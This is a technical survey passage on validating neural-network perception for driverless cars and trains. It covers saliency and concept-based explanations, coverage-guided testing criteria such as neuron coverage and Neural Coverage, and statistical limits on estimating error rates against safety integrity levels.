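A caption that gives away the label is a shortcut, like the zebra crossings in a set of pedestrian photographs, so this result suggests that people may miss shortcuts when they look at maps. The study used only two kinds of map and did not include Grad-CAM. A later study that did, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022), found that explanations made people trust even wrong predictions and did not help them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones.

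### Shifting the road in front of PilotNet

An engineer can also test a map by changing the highlighted part of the image and measuring how the network's output changes. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) applies this test to NVIDIA's PilotNet, a CNN that computes a steering command directly from a camera image. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, whose configuration the designers chose by experiment, followed by three fully connected layers.

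Their method averages the feature maps in each convolutional layer. It enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies it by that layer's average, and repeats this down to the input image. A region stands out if the layers all respond strongly there. The resulting maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On a road without painted lanes they highlighted the parked cars that marked its edge, and in another image the grass beside the road. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although the researchers believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

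The calculation doesn't involve the fully connected layers. Giving those layers random weights would ruin the steering but leave the map unchanged, so the map alone can't show that the highlighted objects influence the steering command.

To test whether the highlighted pixels influence steering, Bojarski and colleagues shifted them sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, while the background stayed in place. They also shifted only the background, and then the whole image. Across 200 images, the median change in steering was nearly as large when they shifted the highlighted regions as when they shifted everything. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

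This is better evidence than a sensible-looking map because it measures how the network responds to a change. The wide margin weakens the evidence somewhat. PilotNet's input is only 66 pixels high and 200 wide, so if the margin applied at that scale, the "highlighted" part may have included much of the scene, and the paper doesn't report how much. A median can also hide exceptions. If the background controlled the steering in 20 of the 200 images, the median might barely change, but those images would matter most for safety.

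### Testing for a concept

A map locates the evidence but doesn't identify it. If it highlights the lower half of a pedestrian, the network might be responding to legs, to shoes or to the pavement between them. Concept methods search the network's activations (the values its units output) for a particular concept.

To test for the concept "leg", an engineer collects images with and without legs, runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer. The engineer then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about legs. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations from the leg images.

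The network may contain this information without using it for the label. Kim and colleagues therefore measure how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept:

S = ∇h · v

where h is the class score as a function of the layer's activations. With two units, v = (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (1.0, −0.5), S is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. It is positive, so a little more "leg" would raise the pedestrian score for this image. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), reports the share of images in a class for which S is positive. Even a meaningless set of pictures yields some vector, so they typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random comparison images and reject concepts whose scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

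In GoogLeNet, TCAV confirmed that stripes matter for "zebra" and red for "fire engine", and it showed that a "female" concept matters for "apron". In the experiment with captions, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had actually relied on. Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, it relied partly on a kind of aneurysm that is typical of a later stage. This fits a known pattern of errors, in which the network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor they consulted wanted to correct the network accordingly.

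An engineer could use the same method to check whether a zebra crossing raises the pedestrian score. But the engineer must first suspect this shortcut and collect pictures of crossings, because the method can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought to test.

### Rules about heads and limbs

Safety requirements are often stated in words, such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". Standard detectors have no output for eyes, so an engineer can't check such a statement directly. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), adapts concept analysis to detectors so that engineers can check these statements. It also uses the method to check whether a network represents body parts the same way regardless of the person's size.

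In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic and Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. They used two detectors with CNN backbones, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. Without changing the detectors, they attached small linear models to a layer of each. These models estimate whether each position in the image shows an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle.

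The rule then becomes a calculation at each pixel. Let a be the estimate that the pixel shows a body part and b the detector's score for a person there. One of the formulas they tried for the truth of "if body part, then person" is

1 − a + ab

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.95, the result is about 0.96, so the rule holds. If the network represents a leg but the detector finds no person, say a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result is 0.19. The calculation adds almost no computing time, so a monitor can run it while the car is driving and raise an alarm when the value is this low.

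Schwalbe and colleagues measured how well the monitor picked out faulty images, meaning those in which the detector had missed a substantial patch of a person. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. They also report a setting for EfficientDet that caught at least 98% of the faulty images, with at least 60% of the alarms correct. An alarm on every image would have done about as well, since it would catch all the faulty images and the published scores suggest that around 60% of the images were faulty. A stricter setting was more informative because at least 95% of its alarms were correct, though it caught only about a tenth of the faulty images.

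The monitor depends on the body-part models, which were imprecise. The overlap between the area a model marked and the body part's true area (the shared area divided by the area covered by either) ranged from 14% for ankles in EfficientDet to 44% for eyes in Mask R-CNN. Some alarms will therefore come from a wrongly detected leg rather than a missed person. A more serious problem is that if the network represents neither the leg nor the person, a and b are both near 0, so the rule counts as satisfied and the monitor raises no alarm.

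The rule was more useful for finding patterns in the errors. Schwalbe and colleagues looked through the images that broke it most clearly and found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box around a person partly hidden by an object, and it seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. An engineer can respond to such findings by collecting the missing kinds of training images.

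### Units and circuits

Researchers can also start with a single unit, rather than a concept, and try to find out what it responds to. *Network Dissection* (2017) compares the region where a unit is active with regions that people have labelled with concepts, such as "wheel" or "grass". Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do, although the mixtures contain the same information.

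However, the matches are often loose. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in the ResNet, the most interpretable network tested, only a small fraction of units overlapped with any concept by more than 4%. A unit active over 200 pixels and a leg covering 100 would pass that threshold by sharing only 12 pixels, out of the 288 they cover together. Only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit. Even a close match doesn't show how removing the unit would affect the labels the network assigns.

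Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a unit responds to. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, explains the usual procedure. It starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase

f(X) − R(X)

where f(X) is the unit's response to the image X and R(X) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. Without the penalty, the result is usually hard to recognise.

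Feature visualisations can mislead. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the units behaved on ordinary photographs. An auditor therefore can't accept a visualisation as proof of what a unit does. The researchers had to alter the networks deliberately to get this result, so it doesn't show that ordinary visualisations are usually wrong.

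Zeiler and Fergus used a different kind of visualisation, which projects a unit's response to a real photograph back onto the pixels. With it they found a feature map that responded to grass in the background rather than to the objects in front of it. They also used it to improve AlexNet, after seeing that the first layer's filters largely missed medium-sized patterns and that its large stride distorted the second layer's features. Reducing the filters from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2 improved accuracy. They could tell from the visualisation what to change, but they still chose the new values by trial.

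Single units are hard to interpret, partly because many respond to several unrelated things. In *Network Analysis for Explanation*, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) had people describe the features in the last convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet, then generated sentences from the features behind each label. The explanation for labelling one photograph an ambulance included "rubber tires or heads of birds". The sentences could still be helpful. When the network labelled a bird on a roof as a snake, the explanation included squiggles, which fits the wavy edges of the tiles. Kuwajima and Tanaka evaluated the system only by judging examples like these.

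Circuit analysis goes further by following the weights between units. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and found a unit that detects cars. Its incoming weights connect it to units that detect windows, mainly in the upper part of its receptive field, and wheels, mainly in the lower part. An engineer can check this explanation of the unit's response against the weights. But the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, so the circuit soon becomes hard to follow.

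Sparse autoencoders are a more recent attempt to separate such mixtures. An autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations after converting them into a much longer list of features. A penalty in training keeps most features at zero for any one image, so that, ideally, each feature stands for one thing. Gorton (2024) applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found detectors for curves at angles that no single unit had seemed to cover. Pach and colleagues (2025) applied it to CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. Changing individual features could alter what a language model connected to CLIP wrote about an image, which is evidence that the features do more than label the image's content.

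Neither study concerns driving, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a large vision network. Even if a sparse autoencoder found a clean "pedestrian" feature, an engineer would have to test whether it responds to a person in a wheelchair.

### Can an explanation validate anything?

Explanations are useful even when a network labels pedestrians correctly in tests, because no test can include every street. An engineer who expects good test results to carry over to new streets is assuming that the network relies on something that will also be present there, such as people's bodies. An explanation can show that this assumption is false.

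Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on held-out pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was judging by gender. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then included more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test. The improvement supports their reading of the maps. The problem had not been apparent from the held-out accuracy.

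Conversely, a good map doesn't show that a network is safe. Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and cat classes still located both animals accurately. They count this as a strength, and it does show that the network retained information about the animals. But an investigator who requested the pedestrian map after a collision could see the pedestrian highlighted even though the network had given "pedestrian" a probability of almost zero.

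## Test generation and coverage measures

Software engineers can test a program without explaining how it works. They run it on chosen inputs, compare the results with the specification, and measure how much of the program the tests exercised. Since 2017, researchers have tried to do the same with neural networks. Their methods find failures, but deciding when to stop testing has been much harder.

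### Why code coverage does not carry over

A hand-written braking routine might brake if an obstacle is closer than the stopping distance and otherwise keep going. Branch coverage is the share of these branches that at least one test has executed. If no test puts an obstacle within the stopping distance, the coverage report lists the braking branch as untested. This is useful because the programmer wrote that branch for a case that the specification treats differently.

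A CNN applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, with no separate branch for pedestrians, so a single photograph executes practically all the code. The ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, but nobody chose those two cases to match a specification. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) write in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that every test exercises almost every neuron (the testing literature's word for a unit), and that behaviour changes only because the neurons' values change.

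A tester also has to know the right answer for each input, which for images usually means paying people to label them. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) emphasise this cost in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers. A programmer can repair ordinary software by correcting the faulty line, but engineers usually repair a network by retraining it with the failed images added. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) warn in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* that the retrained network can differ so much from the old one that it is effectively a new model. Engineers would then have to repeat the earlier tests.

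### Scenes from a parameter space

Computer-generated images do not need to be labelled by hand. In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) built a testing tool that uses such images, with an image generator, a sampler and a display of failures.

The generator places a picture of a car on a road background. In the simplest example, three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's horizontal position, its distance from the camera and the contrast. The setting (0, 0, 0) gives a nearby car on the left with high contrast, and (1, 1, 1) gives a distant car on the right with low contrast. The generator shrinks the car as it moves towards the road's vanishing point, so that its size suits its distance. Testers can also vary the brightness, the background or the model of car. Because the generator sets the car's position and size,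 it can also supply the correct bounding box.

An image of 1,242 by 375 pixels contains about 1.4 million colour values, so varying three settings can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible images, but a tester can search that fraction systematically.

The sampler chooses the settings. Random points leave gaps in some places and form clusters in others, so Dreossi and colleagues used sequences that spread points more evenly. For a single setting, one such sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, and each new point falls into a gap. The unevenness in a region J is its discrepancy,

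D(J) = | (number of points in J)/m − volume of J |

where m is the total number of points. If a region makes up a quarter of the space but contains 400 of 1,000 points, its discrepancy is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. The sequences keep the largest discrepancy of any region small.

The tool can also search for failures directly. After each test, it fits a statistical model that predicts the network's score μ(u) at every untested setting u, together with the uncertainty σ(u) of that prediction. It then tests the setting with the lowest value of

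μ(u) − √β · σ(u)

where β determines how much the uncertainty counts. With √β = 2, a predicted score of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05 gives 0.5, while 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.2 gives 0.3. The sampler picks the latter because the true score there could be much lower. This should find failures with fewer images, but the share of failures among those images will overstate how often the network fails.

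The display plots the car's position against both the detector's confidence and the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. It can also draw the results onto the road background. In the published experiment, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a Honda Civic on a country road and ran two detectors on them. SqueezeDet, which is designed for driving, mostly did well but had a blind spot in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO became less accurate as the car moved away and had a blind spot on the far left. An average score over all 1,000 images would not have shown where the detectors failed.

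These blind spots apply to one car on one background. Covering more conditions quickly multiplies the combinations to test. With ten values per setting, three settings make 1,000 combinations and ten settings make ten billion. The paper also reports no comparison with real photographs, so an oddity in the pasted car might have caused some of the failures. The method finds only failures that depend on the chosen settings, so it will miss a pedestrian detector's failure to recognize wheelchair users if the tester doesn't think to include wheelchairs.

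### Tests that need no labels

A metamorphic test checks how the output responds to a change in the input, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. For example, light fog must not change the label:

f(fog(x)) = f(x)

where f is the network and x the original photograph. If the network labels the photograph "pedestrian" and the foggy version "background", at least one answer is wrong, whatever the picture shows. For a network that steers, the rule would be that the command should hardly change. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, altered driving images in two ways that would suit such a test, by covering parts of the picture to imitate a blocked camera and by varying the light.

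Someone has to decide how far to apply the rule that the network should give the same answer for the original and altered images, because thick fog hides the pedestrian completely. A network also passes if it labels both images "background" when someone is standing in the road. Each test covers only one altered image, whereas a formal proof would cover every change within a stated bound.

Differential testing runs several networks on the same image and looks for disagreements. When two networks give different labels, at least one must be wrong, so people need to label only those images. DeepXplore, the 2017 system that began much of this research, uses the method to generate new test images.

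Comparing networks does not reveal errors they share. Two of the ResNet-50s trained by D'Amour and colleagues disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images, but each mislabelled about 24%. On at least 8% of the images, therefore, both must have given the same wrong label.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

A tester can produce new images indefinitely with any of these methods, so it would help to have a measure of progress. DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image. Suppose a network has four neurons, and three images produce these activations:

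| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Image B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Image C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With t = 0.5, image A covers neurons 1 and 4, so coverage is 50%. Image B activates the same two neurons, so coverage stays at 50%. Image C covers neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%. Neuron 3 never exceeds the threshold. If the tester lowers t to 0.25, the same three images give 100% coverage.

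The threshold matters just as much in real networks. Usman and colleagues measured neuron coverage for the standard test sets of 10,000 images, using LeNet-1, a small version of LeNet, on handwritten digits and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 31.0% | 99.2% |
| 0.75 | 23.8% | 14.0% |

On another version of LeNet, a tenth of the test images were enough to reach the maximum, so the other 9,000 counted for nothing.

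K-multisection coverage is a finer measure. It divides the range of each neuron's activations on the training images into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If every range in the example runs from 0 to 1 and k = 4, there are 16 sections. Image A reaches four of them. Image B now adds one, because neuron 1 has a value between 0.5 and 0.75 for the first time, and image C adds four more. The total is 9 of 16, or 56%. Boundary coverage instead counts activations outside the range seen in training.

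Sign-Sign coverage, adapted from a criterion for safety-critical software, uses pairs of tests to check whether changing the sign of one neuron can change the sign of a neuron in the next layer while the other neurons in the first neuron's layer keep their signs. The tests must show this for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, which makes the criterion hard to satisfy and slow to compute.

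Surprise measures compare the network's activations on a test image with its activations on the training images. One version estimates how rare the activations are among training images of the predicted class. Another uses the ratio

surprise = a/b

where a is the distance from the test image's activations to those of the nearest training image of the same class, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of a different class. If a = 2 and b = 5, the surprise is 0.4. With a = 7 it would be 1.4, so the image looks less like the known pedestrians. Surprise coverage divides a chosen range of surprise values into sections and counts how many the tests fill. Criteria based on individual neurons nevertheless remain the most common kind, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

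### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

Chen and colleagues found that adding ordinary images to a test set can raise coverage at least as much as adding adversarial examples. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the k-section coverage of a ResNet was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%. Early studies had seen coverage rise when they added adversarial examples and concluded that coverage reflects a test set's ability to expose errors, but the rise could have come simply from using more images.

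They then built 500 test sets of equal size per condition for nine pairs of dataset and network, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. K-section coverage correlated negatively with that share in 45% of the 29 cases, and the correlation was above 0.4 in only one. The other criteria that count neurons did little better.

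Sign-Sign coverage was too slow for the full study, so Chen and colleagues tried it only on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.54). The result is clear, but it comes from one network and one method of making adversarial examples.

The surprise measure based on rarity did better, with correlations above 0.4 on five of the nine pairs and about 0.91 on handwritten digits. But the results depended heavily on the upper limit of the range, and engineers have no guide for setting it. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to leave out the most surprising tenth of the values, the correlations on digits fell to between −0.23 and 0.08. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, they fell from at least 0.54 to about −0.85.

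For test sets of ordinary images only, no criterion had a correlation above 0.4 with the share of errors. This matters for a pedestrian classifier, which will mostly process ordinary images, but the test was not very sensitive. The VGG-16 was 96% accurate, so a set of 1,000 images would contain about 39 errors, give or take six. With so little variation between the sets, a correlation would have been hard to detect even for a good criterion.

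Dong and colleagues compared networks instead of test sets. They trained 25 networks on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, then retrained each one separately with three kinds of adversarial example, for a total of 100 networks. They estimated each network's robustness by how much an image has to change before the network labels it differently. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with this estimate, between −0.16 and −0.29. On their scale, −0.29 means that for two networks picked at random, the one with higher coverage is less robust about 65% of the time. Retraining also did not improve robustness more when the new examples had raised coverage more.

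Dong and colleagues' first result undermines the idea that high coverage is a sign of a robust network. It doesn't show whether a test set with higher coverage finds more failures in a given network, because they measured coverage with the same test images for every network of a given dataset.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, raise a more basic objection to judging coverage by adversarial examples, which is that coverage should measure breadth rather than the ability to reveal faults. A test set of only adversarial examples might expose an error with every image and still represent few kinds of scene. Similarly, in ordinary software, a single failing test covers less code than a full set of passing ones. If Kim and colleagues are right, the −0.54 is weak evidence of how well Sign-Sign coverage measures breadth. Safety engineers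 want breadth because it should make undiscovered faults less likely, but that link still needs evidence.

Usman and colleagues tested whether coverage reflects the breadth of a test set by comparing sets of 800 handwritten digits drawn from one class, several classes or all ten. Coverage was highest for the set with all ten classes under 11 of 14 criteria and settings, while the network's accuracy hardly differed between the sets. The result is encouraging, but a tester could have measured this kind of breadth by counting the classes. A useful criterion would also have to detect unlabelled differences, such as a lack of people with umbrellas.

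Another of their experiments used a network with a planted fault that made it classify images with a small white square in the corner as "7". Replacing a tenth of the test images with images containing the square lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 89.6%. Neuron coverage barely changed at any threshold, but k-section and boundary coverage rose.

### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage in 2023 to avoid arbitrary thresholds and sections. It measures how widely the neurons' activations vary and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons, it is

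NLC = (1/m²) Σ |cov(i, j)|

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs, including each neuron with itself. The values for all the layers are then added up. With a single neuron, the formula gives the variance of its activations.

Kim and colleagues show that this value can fall when a tester adds images. If two images give a neuron the activations +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two images with activations +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger test set contains every image in the smaller one, so its coverage should not be lower.

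Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any images that would lower the value. The same four images can then give different results depending on the order in which they are tested. If the images with +10 and −10 come first, the tool ignores the other two and reports 100. If +5 and −5 come first, they give 25, and adding the other two raises the value to 62.5.

To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and recalculated Neural Coverage. The lowest value was 10.42% below the highest for a VGG-16 on ImageNet, but only 0.84% below for a small network on CIFAR-10. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the measure reflects almost nothing about the other layers.

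Neural Coverage has no upper limit either, so a tester can't express it as a percentage or know what value to aim for. Yuan and colleagues reply that coverage of a network isn't comparable to coverage of code, and that testers should make the value as high as possible. Kim and colleagues accept that the measure could still help a program search for new tests. Neuron coverage avoids the problems with order and limits because the number of neurons is fixed, but at low thresholds a few images can bring it to 100%.

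### Coverage as a guide

Guo and colleagues describe such a search. The program starts with ordinary images, alters them slightly and runs the network on the results. It keeps the images that increase coverage and alters them again. The same coverage measure can help choose which images from a large unlabelled collection are worth paying people to label. A measure that can't certify a test set may still be useful for these purposes if it leads to more failures than random alterations would.

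Kim and colleagues cite work by Harel and colleagues, who found that raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and may even reduce the number of faults detected. Engineers who use coverage to guide test generation should therefore compare the results with those of a random search that uses the same amount of computation.

Criteria based on the input space look more promising. Kim and colleagues describe one by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) that reportedly correlates strongly with fault detection. An additional network compresses each image into a short list of features, and the criterion counts the combinations of feature values in the test set. Ten features with five levels each give nearly ten million complete combinations, but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations of two features, which a tester could realistically try to cover. However, the features are derived from example images,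 so they may well fail to represent a kind of pedestrian missing from those examples.

A search guided by coverage usually stops when it reaches a preset value or runs out of computing time. None of these studies identifies a value at which few dangerous failures remain. Programmers seldom reach 100% coverage of ordinary code either, but they can read an untested branch and decide whether it matters. Usman and colleagues found a neuron that no test image had activated, and suggested that either the tests were inadequate or the network didn't need the neuron.

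## Statistical estimates of the error rate

A standard statistical calculation gives the number of tests that a classifier must pass before an engineer can conclude that its error rate is below a chosen limit. Coverage criteria provide no such stopping point. However, photographs of streets and railway lines may not meet the calculation's assumptions.

### How many tests without a failure

Suppose a classifier misses a pedestrian with probability p. An engineer tests it on n pedestrian images, chosen independently and representative of those it will process in use. The probability that it labels all of them correctly is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a perfect result would take a lot of luck. To find how large p can be before such luck has a probability of only 5%, the engineer solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

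p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors on n test images, the 95% upper limit on its error probability is about 3/n. If the true probability were above the limit, the classifier would have had less than a 5% chance of making no errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 100 images, the approximation gives 0.03 and the exact limit is 0.0295. Showing with 95% confidence that the error probability is below 10⁻⁴ per image therefore takes about 30,000 images without an error.

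One error raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineer needs about 47,000 images to support the same claim. The engineer can't avoid this by retraining the network on the image it got wrong and repeating the test on the same set, because the network has now learned from part of the test.

The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all the images. If three of the 30,000 show wheelchair users, the limit for wheelchair users is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%.

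### Required failure rates

Engineers grade safety-related equipment by safety integrity level (SIL), a scale developed by the International Electrotechnical Commission. The table shows the highest failure rates allowed at each level, as listed in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024). The last column applies the 3/n bound to the hourly rates, treating each hour of operation as one test.

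| Level | Failures per use (parts in occasional use) | Failures per hour (parts in continuous use) | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

One vehicle running day and night would take about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours. Some industries set their own limits. Goldman and Tsotsos cite 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft.

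A classifier that processes 10 images a second handles 36,000 an hour. If every error were a hazard, keeping the hazard rate (the expected number of dangerous failures per hour) to 10⁻⁷ would require an error probability of at most about 3 × 10⁻¹² per image. If the images were also independent, demonstrating this with the 3/n bound would require about 10¹² test images classified without an error, which is more than anyone could label.

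Most errors are not hazards. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, describe a CNN that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. They count an error as a failure only in some cases, for example when it exceeds a set bound. A car's tracker can also keep following an object that the classifier misses in one frame. The tolerable error rate per image is therefore higher than 3 × 10⁻¹², so fewer test images are needed.

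Successive video frames are not independent, so the engineer needs more images than the formula gives. Twenty successive frames of the same person in the same light are closer to one test than to twenty. An hour of video in which 50 people appear may have 36,000 frames but be equivalent to little more than 50 tests. Dependence also makes long runs of misses more likely, and a tracker can't bridge them.

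Nobody has a general formula for the combined effect. It's simpler to count hours of operation or encounters with pedestrians instead of images, though the test must still represent the conditions of use.

### Image datasets as quota samples

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets are usually not random samples. In a random sample, every image that the classifier could encounter has a known chance of selection. Nobody can draw such a sample from all possible street scenes, because no list of them exists. Dataset makers usually use quota sampling instead, in which they choose some classes, decide how many images they want of each, and fill these quotas from search engines or by taking photographs.

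The quotas control only the properties that somebody thought of. A dataset may have the right share of night scenes, but most of them may come from well-lit city centres. Photographers prefer good weather, people pose when they notice a camera, and a web search returns popular pictures first. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a 1934 study in which Jerzy Neyman examined a sample of Italian towns that matched the country on selected characteristics but was unsatisfactory on the others.

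An error estimate can be biased if the test set has a different mix of conditions from the one the classifier encounters in operation. Suppose a pedestrian classifier has an error rate of 1% by day and 5% at night, and 20% of the pedestrians it encounters appear at night. Its true error rate is 1.8%. If only 5% of the test images show night scenes, the expected estimate is 1.2%. A larger test set with the same mix narrows the confidence interval around 1.2% but does not remove the bias.

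Goldman and Tsotsos express the problem in a formula from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images the classifier could encounter and n the number in the test set. The mean squared error of the estimated accuracy is

E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

where σ² is the variance of accuracy from image to image, at most 1/4. The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between an image being in the test set and the classifier labelling it correctly. It is positive if the test set contains too many easy images. In a random sample ρ² averages only 1/(N − 1), so the error shrinks as n grows. In a quota sample ρ is unknown, and the test images alone can't reveal it. If it takes the highest value they allow, n cancels out and the limit on the mean squared error is about 1/4. The estimate could then be wrong by 50 percentage points, however many images the engineer collected.

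That is a worst case, and it assumes the engineer knows nothing about how the images were collected. Goldman and Tsotsos also draw too strong a conclusion from a second calculation. They suppose that a test set contains half of all possible images and that ρ is about 0.1, which gives a typical error of up to 5 points. From this they conclude that getting within 5 points always requires half of all possible images. But ρ can't stay at 0.1 when the test set is a tiny fraction of the whole. A bound they quote themselves limits it to about 0.000003 for a billion images out of 10²⁰. A small quota sample may be accurate or badly wrong, and the engineer cannot tell which from the formula.

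The paper's weaker claim, that more images do not correct a biased selection, is well supported. The paper cites a US vaccination survey in which answers from 250,000 people were about as accurate as those from a random sample of 10 would have been.

Weighting can help in simple cases. In the example above, an engineer who knows that 20% of encounters happen at night can give the night images more weight and recover the 1.8%. This works only if the night images in the test set resemble those on the road. Goldman and Tsotsos add that weighting cannot make up for images that had no chance of being selected, such as scenes that nobody uploaded.

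### Where random sampling is possible

Goldman and Tsotsos make an exception for hospitals. Someone who collects every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year can treat them as a random sample of that hospital's images, if its X-rays change little from year to year. They accept that accuracy measured on a sufficiently large random sample is reliable. Applying the measured accuracy to a neighbouring hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays are similar.

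Engineers can sample vehicle journeys at random more often than the general argument suggests. A railway company could record every journey on a line for a year and draw a random sample, and a carmaker could do the same with cars whose owners agree to send recordings. They would have to sample whole journeys instead of individual frames, because frames from the same journey are very similar. The estimated error rate would apply to that line or fleet, and to future journeys only as long as conditions stayed the same. A new camera or an unusually snowy winter could invalidate it.

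Such a sample would be good enough to measure an error rate of 1%, or even 0.01%, but it would contain too few rare events to measure a rate near 10⁻⁷ per hour. The objection about quota samples is therefore strongest for collections of web photographs. For recordings from a fixed route, the required number of hours is the greater problem.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend that engineers judge a network by its decision process instead of its accuracy, and that nobody deploy a model in a safety-critical domain until someone can understand why it makes a given decision. This would help engineers identify networks that rely on shortcuts, such as recognising ships by the water around them, even when their accuracy is high. But current explanation methods are not reliable enough to replace a test. In the experiment with captions, people who studied attribution maps did barely better than guessing.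 Engineers also have to check explanations on a selection of images, which may be as unrepresentative as a test set. No explanation method gives a failure rate to compare with the SIL table.

### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen reach a much more optimistic conclusion in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They analyse a freight train that runs without staff on open lines, where a car may be stuck on a level crossing or a fallen tree may block the track. The hazard is that the detector reports a clear track when there is an obstacle. They set the tolerable rate for this hazard at 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure for SIL 3, because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

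They limit the claim to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds. They think convincing safety evidence for driverless high-speed passenger trains is currently infeasible.

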